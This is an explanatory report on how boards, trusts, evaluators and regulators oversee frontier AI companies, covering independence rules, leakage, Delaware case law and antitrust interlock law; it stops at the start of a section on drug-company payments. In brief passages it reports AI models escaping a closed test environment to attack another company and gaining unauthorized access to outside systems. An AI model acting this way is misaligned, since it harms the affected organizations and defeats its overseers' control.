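# Board independence and information leakage in organizations that oversee frontier AI

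## Who oversees frontier AI companies, and how can their oversight fail?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training one costs so much that only a handful of companies do it. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's act on large AI developers, archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The act also lists the dangers it addresses: expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human supervision; and a model that evades its developer's control. Its threshold for "catastrophic" is a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

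Company directors, trustees, outside testers and civil servants all help oversee frontier AI companies. They often know the people they oversee. They may have worked at the company or a competitor, own shares in one, or live with someone who does. They also read documents that would be very valuable to a competitor.

### What a board does

A board of directors is the small group at the top of a company that hires and fires the chief executive, decides long-term plans and leaves daily operations to managers. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are registered in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* says a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and can remove or sue them.

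Directors owe the company two duties, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own or anyone else's, so they may not profit from its confidential information. It generally also requires them to keep that information secret, although JD Supra's *Practical Tips on Board Confidentiality* warns that the exact scope of this obligation is uncertain. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They may rely on what managers send them, but they must read it critically.

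An independent director is a board member with no tie to the company or its managers that is likely to sway their judgement, though the exact test varies from rule to rule. A conflict of interest is a tie or interest that gives an overseer a reason to depart from their duty, whether or not they act on it.

### Five kinds of overseer

The first kind is an ordinary company board, like that of Google's parent, Alphabet. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. In young technology companies, investors usually hold some of the board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on a seat because it lowers the risk of investing in a startup.

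An ordinary board answers to shareholders, which is a problem when a company could harm other people. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own structure, acknowledges that all the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable push them towards shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both become public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters oblige directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. But the public cannot elect, remove or sue the directors of such a company. Each company has therefore put another body above its board.

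OpenAI's parent, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt a model's release.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors and are supposed to hold no financial stake in it. They do not run the company or approve its models, and Anthropic expected from the start that the board would continue to make the major decisions.

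Outside evaluators are organizations that test a company's models or inspect its safety work without being part of the company. Some now place staff, called embedded assessors, inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. However, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

The last kind of overseer is the government tester, which in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its staff have evaluated frontier models, including for abilities that bear on national security.

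Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that the choice of structure matters much. She argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their charters promise. If she is right, a company's need for money skews decisions even when its overseers have no personal ties. Personal ties are a narrower problem that can arise under all five arrangements.

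### Three different failures

People who complain that a company is badly overseen tend to conflate three problems: an overseer may have biased judgement, give away secrets, or never hear important information. Each problem can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

An overseer with a tie to a company can weigh the evidence in good faith, leak nothing, and still be biased. Money is the obvious source of bias. Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls, and the law professor Ellen Aprill says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She is judging their incentives and doesn't point to a particular decision that went wrong. Bias is usually hard to show in a particular decision because the minutes of a meeting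 don't distinguish a biased vote from an unbiased one.

Leakage occurs when someone passes confidential information, deliberately or not, to a person not entitled to it. The most obvious channel is an interlock, in which one person sits on the boards of two companies. If the companies compete, it is a horizontal interlock. A director can also leak information to an employer or an investor, as in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024). In 2023, shareholders of Illumina, a genetics company, elected to its board a man who worked for the investor Carl Icahn. Although he had agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing confidential information, he passed privileged board material to Icahn's companies, which used it to draft a lawsuit against other directors. The judge struck the parts of the complaint that used this material.

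That leak was deliberate, but information can also pass without anyone handing over a file. The same opinion recalls an older case about two men who managed an investment fund and also sat on a company's board. A judge later wrote that they necessarily shared what they learned with the fund because, as human beings, they "could not partition their brains". A rule about documents does not cover this, because people carry what they have read into their next conversation.

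The third failure concerns the overseer who never hears about the problem. OpenAI's board gave a version of this complaint in November 2023 when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. (He was back within days.)

In a more recent case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, wrote that the public does not know whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about earlier containment failures. This gap in the public record does not prove that anyone withheld information from the committee. Staff can also fail to report a problem because they do not yet understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but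 that nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July.

All overseers are vulnerable to some degree because they depend on the organization they oversee for information, access and often expertise. Companies could reduce this dependence by having internal auditors or a senior risk officer routinely report problems, but few have promised to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk officer was also zero. The scores measure written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse.

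### Why the cures pull against each other

Overseers with no ties to AI companies would be less prone to bias, but it is hard to find any who understand the subject. Fan and Nguyen describe an "insular world" of AI startups that compete for the same small group of talent. They note that by November 2023, OpenAI was offering up to $10 million to lure top researchers from rival firms. Most of the people best able to judge a safety claim have worked for one of these companies or with friends who still work at one.

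Paul Christiano's career shows how small the field is. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post, records that he left in April 2024 to join the government body that is now CAISI. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He would also become an observer on the company's board, attending meetings and receiving the papers without a vote. In about three years he has served a trust, a government tester and a nonprofit parent, and the trust and the nonprofit oversee competing companies.

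Nothing in that record suggests misconduct, and each body had clear reasons to want him. Christiano remained a senior adviser at CAISI, but according to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, and ideally out of its papers and discussion too. Evaluating frontier models was part of his work for the government, so the recusal protects the government's judgement but loses it some expertise.

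A board could instead recruit only outsiders. Its members would be less open to bias because they would have no old colleagues to favour, but they would need someone to explain why a test result matters. That person would probably be a manager at the company, so it would be easier for managers to keep the board uninformed.

Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. The obvious way to prevent leaks is an information barrier, a rule or technical control that keeps certain people from seeing certain information, but this also leaves fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. Delaware law, by contrast, favors broad access for directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery has repeatedly called a director's right to company information "essentially unfettered". The board may withhold legally privileged material from a director in only three situations: the director's side agreed to it beforehand,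 the board openly set up a special committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the company have become adversaries. This right is strong on paper, but it does little for a director who doesn't know that there is something to ask for.

Whether information should stay secret also depends on what it is. A training method is a trade secret that is worth money to a rival, and the public loses little if it stays hidden. The case for withholding a detailed description of a dangerous capability is about safety, since publishing it may help attackers. Lessons about what goes wrong, however, may be something rivals ought to know. After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.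 Anthropic had not noticed these cases before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues that developers should openly share evidence about risks and about how well their protections work.

California's act lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These reports stay out of public records, so officials learn things that rivals and attackers do not. However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly requires actual death, injury or other serious harm, so a safeguard that fails only in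 a laboratory test would probably not qualify.

One document may contain all three sorts of information. This is common with safety findings, which are results about how well an AI system's safeguards work, or about capabilities and past behavior that bear on its risks. To explain why a safeguard failed, for example, engineers may have to describe how they trained the model.

### A director with a partner at a rival

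Suppose a woman sits on the board of Lab A and her partner is an executive at Lab B, its closest competitor. She sits on only one board, so there is no interlock. A week before a board meeting, Lab A's engineers send her a paper reporting that a safeguard meant to stop the next model from helping with cyberattacks does not work. The paper describes how testers got past the safeguard. Because the engineers blame the training, it also describes in some detail how they trained the model.

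Bias might lead her to vote for delay, since every month that Lab A waits benefits Lab B and therefore her household. Delay may also be the right decision, so her colleagues cannot tell which reason moved her, and perhaps she cannot either. Or she might vote to release the model so that nobody can accuse her of favouring her partner. In both cases, the relationship has influenced the decision without any information reaching Lab B.

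A leak could be as small as a remark over dinner that the launch may be delayed. Lab B could plan around that without learning anything about the training method. She might also speak up out of conscience, because she knows that Lab B relies on the same kind of safeguard and thinks it should check. Her warning might well make Lab B's model safer, but it would still be leakage, because she would be giving a competitor confidential information that she had no right to share. And if her partner asked why the safeguard fails, an honest answer would point directly to the training method.

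In the third failure, the director never sees the paper. Lab A's lawyers, who know about her partner, might take her off the distribution list. That would deal with the leak and most of the bias. But if she is the only director who has ever trained a model, the others may read a one-line summary, "safeguard testing continues", and approve the release. Even if she had no partner, the paper could fail to reach her because the engineers mistook the safeguard failure for a glitch in the test and never wrote it.

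## What does the law forbid, and what does it leave to the company?

No American law deals specifically with the personal ties of people who oversee AI companies. Stock exchanges define who counts as an independent director, Delaware judges decide whether a tie disqualifies a director in a particular dispute, and federal antitrust law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Companies and their investors settle most of the rest by contract.

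### What the stock exchanges test

A Nasdaq-listed company must normally have a majority of independent directors. Under Nasdaq's rule 5605, the board must determine that a director has no relationship that would interfere with their independent judgement, but some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks. A director does not count as independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, or has paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, apart from fees for board service.

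The rule treats a close relative's ties in much the same way, although a relative's job at the company counts only if they are an executive officer. Relatives include in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home. Payments between the company and another organization can also count if the director or a relative is a partner, executive or controlling shareholder there. They count if they exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue for the year, whichever is more, in the current year or any of the previous three.

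These tests all concern ties to the company itself. The director imagined earlier, whose partner is an executive at a rival lab, would pass them all unless the two labs also did business with each other. They might, since cloud-computing companies sell to AI labs whose models compete with their own. Her fellow directors could still decide that the relationship interferes with her judgement, but the specific tests would not require them to.

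Nasdaq relaxes its rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees for pay and nominations, but it must still have an independent audit committee. The exemption matters for Anthropic because a trust elects most of its directors. Nasdaq's rules do not apply to a company that has not listed its shares.

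### How Delaware judges weigh friendship

A Delaware judge asks a narrower question, whether a particular director can be impartial about a particular decision, given who stands to gain from it. This question often comes up when a shareholder wants to sue in the company's name. That decision normally belongs to the board, so the shareholder has to show that too many of the directors could not consider it impartially.

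*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, a 2003 opinion available on Justia, shows how much weight a judge may give to social ties. The software company Oracle had asked two Stanford professors on its board to investigate whether fellow directors had traded on inside information. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor, and two others were major donors to the university. The investigators wanted the case dropped, but the judge refused because the possibility that these ties had biased them was "too substantial for this court to ignore."

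A year later, in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court was much less receptive to a similar argument. A shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company argued that its directors could not judge her impartially because they were her friends. The court held that directors do not lose their independence by moving in the same social circles, attending the same weddings or calling each other friends. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their own reputation than the friendship.

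The two decisions can be reconciled because the burden of proof fell on different sides. Oracle's committee had to prove that it was independent, whereas the shareholder in *Beam* had to overcome a presumption that the directors were. In most disputes over a director's independence, the shareholder bears the burden, as in *Beam*, so a friendship that nobody can document in detail will rarely matter in court.

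*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what kinds of facts are enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people, and a shareholder wanted to sue the managers and directors. One director, W. J. Rankin, had spent 28 years at the company and owed his rise to the chief executive's family. The family had also helped raise money for a college building named after Rankin. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, even though Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on another matter.

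The same decision is also relevant to overseers who never hear bad news. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and did not require managers to report on it regularly. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system to monitor the risks most central to the business. An AI company's directors could face the same argument about dangerous models. But the standard is lenient, and a board that has a reporting system and pays attention to its reports will usually meet the standard, even if the system misses something.

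### What the 2025 amendments changed

In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which amended its corporate law to create "safe harbors" for transactions in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. If disinterested directors or shareholders approve the deal by the prescribed steps, a court can no longer block it or award damages for breach of duty. Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that the bill also defined a controlling shareholder, set standards for directors' independence and revised shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now inspect mainly formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, whereas evidence of a friendship or a leak is more likely to be in emails.

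The change that matters most for personal ties is that courts must now presume a director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party, if a listed company's board has determined that the director meets the exchange's test of independence. A challenger can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the matter, or a material relationship with someone who does. Passing the exchange's test therefore gives a director an advantage in court, even though the test does not cover ties to rivals.

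Shareholders challenged the safe harbors, and their application to past deals, as unconstitutional. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld both in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on February 27, 2026. The decision was unanimous, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which welcomed the amendments for the certainty they give to companies making deals. The old law still governs lawsuits filed before February 17, 2025, the day legislators announced the bill.

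The Court of Chancery first interpreted the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley*, decided on June 15, 2026. Gibson Dunn's *In a Decision of First Impression, the Court of Chancery Applies Amended* (2026) describes how the new rule interacts with the older test for suing in a company's name. The court held that the presumption applies to independence disputes generally, including those outside the safe harbors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that the court read the word "substantial" as setting a higher standard than the previous law.

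Vice Chancellor Will applied the presumption again that August in *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026). In 2023 the investor Martin Franklin had bid for Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker whose chief executive was his son Michael. A shareholder later sued the board for approving the sale. Because the case was at an early stage, the judge took the shareholder's allegations as true.

The board's executive chairman, Irwin Simon, had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract that depended on the sale. One director, Ira Lamel, had worked for Simon at another company and earned at least $12 million there. That work had ended about a decade before the sale, so Will found the relationship too old to matter. Another director, Denise Faltischek, had earned more than $20 million from jobs under Simon and still worked for him. This relationship was material, even though the company's board had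 declared her independent under Nasdaq's rules. Will still dismissed the claim against her because nothing suggested that she had known about Simon's contract, so she could not have been acting to protect it.

Simon also had long-standing business ties to Martin Franklin, and the shareholder wanted the judge, Will, to count Faltischek's indirect link to the buyer through Simon. Will refused because, under the amended law, a material relationship counts only if the other person has a material interest in the deal, and that person's relationship with someone else is not an interest. This could matter a good deal in frontier AI, where a director of one lab may be linked to a rival only through an old colleague.

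### Sitting on two competitors' boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law of 1914, forbids one person to serve at the same time as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The section counts as officers only those the board elects or chooses, so the ban does not cover every senior employee.

Holding both positions is itself the violation, so nobody has to prove that the interlock did any harm. It is illegal even if the director was scrupulous and the companies competed fiercely throughout. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate their decisions or exchange secrets. In *TRW v. FTC* (1981), an appeals court described the aim as "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations."

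Small overlaps are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which adjusts the thresholds every year, set them for 2026 at $54,402,000 and $5,440,200. The larger figure is the minimum size of each company, measured by its capital, surplus and undivided profits. The smaller one concerns "competitive sales", which the official text at GovInfo defines as a company's revenue in its last fiscal year from products that compete with the other company's. An interlock is lawful if any of these is true:

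- either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200;
- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its total sales;
- each company's competitive sales are below 4% of its total sales.

These exceptions fit AI badly. A lab might spend billions of dollars on research before it sells anything, and until then one of its directors could lawfully sit on a competitor's board. A giant technology company's competing sales can be worth billions and still amount to less than 2% of its revenue. In both cases the director could see research plans that would be very valuable to the other company.

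Under the provision in FindLaw's *Interlocking directorates and officers*, a director who was eligible when elected may stay for a year after a change in a company's affairs makes it unlawful to serve on both boards. If someone sat on the boards of an AI lab and a chip designer, and the chip designer started selling its own AI model, that director would have a year to leave one of the boards and would keep receiving papers from both until then.

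### Microsoft and OpenAI

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023. In November 2023, after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Microsoft gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, held the seat until July 2024. Microsoft was by then OpenAI's largest backer and its supplier of computing power, and it also sold AI products.

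Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, sued OpenAI in August 2024. That November he added Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton to the case and claimed that both seats had violated Section 8. According to his complaint, the observer seat let Microsoft "keep a close eye on its non-profit golden goose." He asked the court to forbid such interlocks and to stop the companies from benefiting from any information they had wrongly obtained.

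The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (2025), in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission*, told the judge how they thought she should read the law but took no position on the facts. They argued that a company violates Section 8 if it places an agent or deputy on a competitor's board, because otherwise it could evade the law by sending someone else. They were less clear about observers. They wrote that a person "cannot evade liability by serving as an 'observer'", but then added that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", such as when a company uses one to get into a meeting it could not lawfully attend.

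They also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a case. A company that learned a secret through an interlock could keep using it after the director leaves, for as long as it stays sensitive. If a tie falls outside the wording of Section 8, the FTC can try Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition", including conduct that only comes close to violating antitrust law.

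Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* (2025) notes that the statement, though issued under the departing Biden administration, had the support of all the FTC's commissioners, including the Republican whom Donald Trump had chosen as its next chairman. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, cautions that courts may not always read Section 8 as the agencies do.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the Section 8 claim because Musk and his fellow plaintiffs lacked standing. She therefore did not have to decide the question about observers. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board more than a year and a half before the plaintiffs made the claim, and Templeton had left four months before it. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that an interlock was likely to recur, and they offered little except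 interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about having resigned.

The agencies had relied on *TRW*, in which the court heard the case even though the director had resigned before the FTC filed its complaint. Gonzalez Rogers said that later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from following *TRW* in this case. A defendant cannot end a lawsuit by resigning after it begins, but these plaintiffs had no live claim when they sued. On this reading, someone could sit on two competitors' boards for years and resign when a private lawsuit looks likely, and no court would rule on their conduct.

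The ruling also did not decide whether Section 8 had ever applied to Hoffman's two seats. Microsoft's revenue in the fiscal year to June 2022 was about $198 billion. If less than about $4 billion of that came from products that competed with OpenAI's, the 2% exception would have covered his last months on the board. A narrower set of Musk's claims, about OpenAI's change from charity to profit-making, went to trial in 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims on May 18.

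Most enforcement happens without a trial. The Justice Department and FTC said in their statement that the government had undone or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in the previous few years. In December 2024, for example, after a Justice Department investigation, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of the game developer Epic Games and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there. The FTC had earlier acted against a planned interlock between two energy companies, EQT and Quantum.

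The penalty is mild, since the director only has to give up one of the positions. Cadwalader points out that an interlock can also serve as evidence of an illegal agreement between the companies, which can lead to damages or criminal fines. The firm thinks companies mostly comply by screening candidates before appointing them. A company that doesn't ask candidates about observer seats could miss a tie like the one Microsoft had with OpenAI.

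### Who falls outside Section 8

A director's spouse can run a competitor without creating an interlock, because Section 8 prohibits the same person from holding both positions. The agencies' theory about deputies would apply only if the competitor were acting through the director, and marriage does not show that. Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until March 2023 and the mother of several of Musk's children, is the best-known example of a director with a family tie to the founder of a rival.

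The prohibition probably doesn't cover trustees either. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors, but they are not directors or officers themselves. Someone could in principle help choose most of Anthropic's board while sitting on the board of a competitor. The agencies might argue that the trustee was acting through the directors the trust elected, but they would then have to show that the trust itself was in effect serving as a director. The power to elect directors seems a weak basis for that on its own.

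Nonprofit status does not automatically exempt a director from Section 8, which applies to corporations "engaged in whole or in part in commerce". A nonprofit can be one, but its sales may be hard to measure. A charity like the OpenAI Foundation may sell nothing while the company beneath it sells a great deal, so a director who served only the charity could argue that the charity had no competitive sales. The FTC could not easily use Section 5 instead, because its authority under that section generally covers only organizations that operate for profit.

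An investor may own shares in two competing labs, since owning shares is not the same as serving on a board. Sending a different employee to each board is riskier. No individual then holds two seats, but some courts have accepted that the investor itself may be serving on both boards through its deputies. The outcome depends on the facts, including whether the directors act for the investor or exercise their own judgement.

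OpenAI has dealt with part of this problem by contract. In a sworn declaration to Gonzalez Rogers's court, Altman denied having told investors in 2024 that they could not back competitors. He said that certain investors received confidential information on an ongoing basis, and that OpenAI would end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. Musk's side called the arrangement an illegal boycott. The judge found no good evidence of one and noted that the restriction might serve a legitimate purpose, but she did not settle the point. Such a clause can cover an investor who sits on no board, but the company must enforce it, which may be awkward when it needs the investor's money.

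### Keeping the company's secrets

The duty of confidentiality also covers directors who have no seat at a competitor, as *Dodiya* illustrates. Michael Franklin became Whole Earth's interim chief executive in January 2023 and ten days later allegedly sent his father's investment firm a confidential 54-page report that valued the company at $9.73 a share, when the shares were trading at $3.84. His father's side built up a stake of 19.8% and then offered $4.00 a share for the rest.

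When the bid arrived, Michael Franklin recused himself. The board asked him to promise in writing not to seek or share information about the sale, and put him on leave when he refused. He resigned as chief executive in October but remained a director. Later that month the company sent him board papers that included material on the sale, and a week later he attended a meeting where directors discussed his father's offer.

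Will held that his recusal did not remedy the earlier disclosures, and she let the claim against him proceed. She also found it conceivable that the rest of the board had been grossly negligent, because they restored his access knowing that he had leaked before and had refused to promise to stop. But she dismissed the claims against the directors who had no stake in the deal, because Whole Earth's charter protected them from damages for carelessness. Delaware allows a charter to do this, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who leaks may therefore have to pay damages, while colleagues who carelessly let it happen usually will not.

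The precedents Will cites involve directors or managers who tipped off a favoured bidder, helped a potential investor at the company's expense or used secrets for their own benefit. None closely resembles the case of a director who warns a competitor that a shared safeguard does not work. That director would still be disclosing the company's information, but a court would have to decide how much the motive mattered.

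### Reporting back to an investor

It is disputed whether a director appointed by an investor may share company information with that investor. Investors usually expect such a director to keep them informed. But the director owes loyalty to the whole company, and its other shareholders receive no such briefings.

Delaware courts have accepted that a director may share information with an investor if the investor has the power to appoint the director, through a contract or its own votes, or if the director also owes legal duties to the investor, as the manager of a fund does. In the Illumina case, the judge found that neither condition applied to Carl Icahn's employee. Icahn had nominated him, but the shareholders as a group had elected him.

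Sharing board information with an investor is easiest to defend when the director also runs the investor's fund, because the director can't forget what they learned on the board while working there. But an investor may have stakes in several companies in the same field, so a briefing that Delaware law permits could lead to secrets reaching a competitor, which is the danger Section 8 is meant to prevent. Companies can reduce this risk with a confidentiality agreement that specifies what the director may share, who may receive it, and what happens if the investor backs a rival.

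The same reasoning might help the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, since both choose directors. If an investor with the power to appoint a director is allowed to hear what that director knows, a nonprofit parent or a trust has a good argument that it is too. That would make it harder for managers to withhold information from such a body, but it would also give confidential papers to people whom Section 8 probably does not cover.

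### Permission to invest elsewhere

The duty of loyalty also bars directors from taking business opportunities that belong to the company. In the classic case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a company that sold candy and soft drinks acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself, using his employer's money and facilities. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares. In general, directors may not take an opportunity for themselves if it is in the company's line of business, the company could afford it, and the company has an interest in it.

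This is a serious obstacle for venture capitalists, whose job is to find such opportunities. If one of them sits on an AI lab's board and several researchers leave to found a startup, the lab could claim that it should have had the first chance to invest. Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporate code has let a company give up that claim in advance, either in its charter or by a board decision, for particular opportunities or whole classes of them. Economists have since used the spread of these waivers across several states as a natural experiment on the effects of shared directors.

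A waiver covers only the opportunity. The director may invest in the startup, and may join its board if Section 8 allows it, but may not use the lab's confidential information to decide how much the startup is worth or what it should build. That limit is hard to enforce, because an investor who has just read a lab's research plans will have a better idea of which startups are promising, and could honestly attribute the decision to back one to experience.

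## Do friendships, family ties and money change how overseers decide?

Nasdaq's independence rule covers jobs, payments and relatives, and Delaware judges want detailed proof before they treat a friend as biased. Many directors therefore count as independent even though they know the chief executive well. Economists have found that boards with many such directors tend to pay the chief executive more and are slower to dismiss one who performs badly. The evidence on whether money from drug companies changes experts' decisions is more mixed. A board can also, arguably, be too independent, because managers may tell it less.

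### Directors who know the chief executive

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. They could not observe friendships, so they recorded whether each director shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. Under the usual definition of independence, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim also required independent directors to have no such social ties, the figure fell to 62%.

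One of their examples is Cardinal Health, a drug distributor. In 2000 it had 13 directors, ten of whom counted as independent. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Four more of the ten had social ties to the chief executive. That left five of the 13 directors who both counted as independent and had no social ties to the chief executive.

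Hwang and Kim found that a conventionally independent board made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. Chief executives whose boards were also socially independent were paid $3.3 million less on average, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Among companies with conventionally independent boards, the chief executive's pay and job depended less on the company's performance where social ties were common.

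Hwang and Kim note that the extra pay was followed by worse operating results. The alternative explanation, that a chief executive with a harder job might deserve more pay and also need a friendlier board, does not predict this. However, their measure of friendship is crude. Two people from the same region may never have met, and a shared background could also indicate something other than friendship, such as similar opinions about how to run a company.

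Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, had a larger sample and a better way to separate cause from effect. They looked for documented contact through past jobs at the same company, current seats on another company's board, membership of the same club or charity, or attendance at the same school at the same time. A simple comparison of companies could mislead, because a company in trouble may change its board, so they examined what happened after an independent director died or reached the company's retirement age. Poor results rarely cause either.

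The study found 967 such departures of directors at large and medium-sized American companies between 2000 and 2007. In 151 of them, the director had a tie to the chief executive. The market value of those companies then rose by about 7% relative to the book value of their assets, compared with companies that had lost a director without a tie. Takeovers may be one reason, since the chief executive usually proposes them and the board has to approve them. Companies whose directors had many ties to the chief executive made more bids, and each bid cost their shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than bids by other companies.

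However, only 17 of the directors with ties died. The rest retired, and some may have chosen when to leave, because companies do not always enforce their retirement ages. The deaths alone show a similar pattern, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eight. Most versions of the main estimate also fall just short of statistical significance.

Fracassi and Tate also checked whether the reforms that followed the corporate scandals of the early 2000s had reduced these ties. Boards had become formally more independent, but the share of directors with ties to the chief executive had not changed significantly.

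### Who picks the directors

A chief executive who wants an easy board can appoint strangers who already admire the company instead of friends. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Analysts' published recommendations show what they thought of a company before it appointed them. About 82% of these analysts' recommendations had been to buy, compared with about 57% of other analysts' recommendations. They had also been relatively poor at their jobs, so companies were probably not choosing them for their insight.

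Former analysts are a small and unusual group of directors, and their optimism before their appointment does not show how they voted afterward. But they would have passed any independence test that covers only money and family.

The measure in *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) requires no knowledge of anyone's friends or opinions. It counts a director as "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, on the theory that the chief executive probably had a say in the appointment. A board's co-option is the share of its directors who are co-opted. Across roughly 1,500 American companies from 1996 to 2010, it averaged 0.47.

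Boards are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues estimate that this link weakened by about two-thirds when co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between boards. Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more and spent more on buildings and equipment. The researchers read the extra spending as a sign that nobody was restraining the chief executive. The overall percentage of independent directors explained little. Oversight was stronger where more independent directors had joined before the chief executive took office, but these directors held only about a third of the seats.

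The reforms of the early 2000s, which were meant to make boards stricter, required companies without a majority of independent directors to recruit some. Every recruit joined under the sitting chief executive, so these boards became more co-opted. Coles and colleagues used this change to test whether co-option itself weakens oversight, and most of their results held up.

Their data do not record which chief executives the board fired, so they counted a departure as forced if the person was under 60. This includes people who left for better jobs and misses anyone fired at 60 or older. The assumption that the chief executive influences appointments is also open to question. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) examined who first recommended new independent directors. Where companies disclosed this, a search firm made the recommendation in 44% of cases, a sitting independent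 director in 30%, and the chief executive or another executive in 20%. But companies did not disclose the source for 74% of the new directors, and a search firm may well ask the chief executive what sort of person to look for.

### Experts who take money from drug companies

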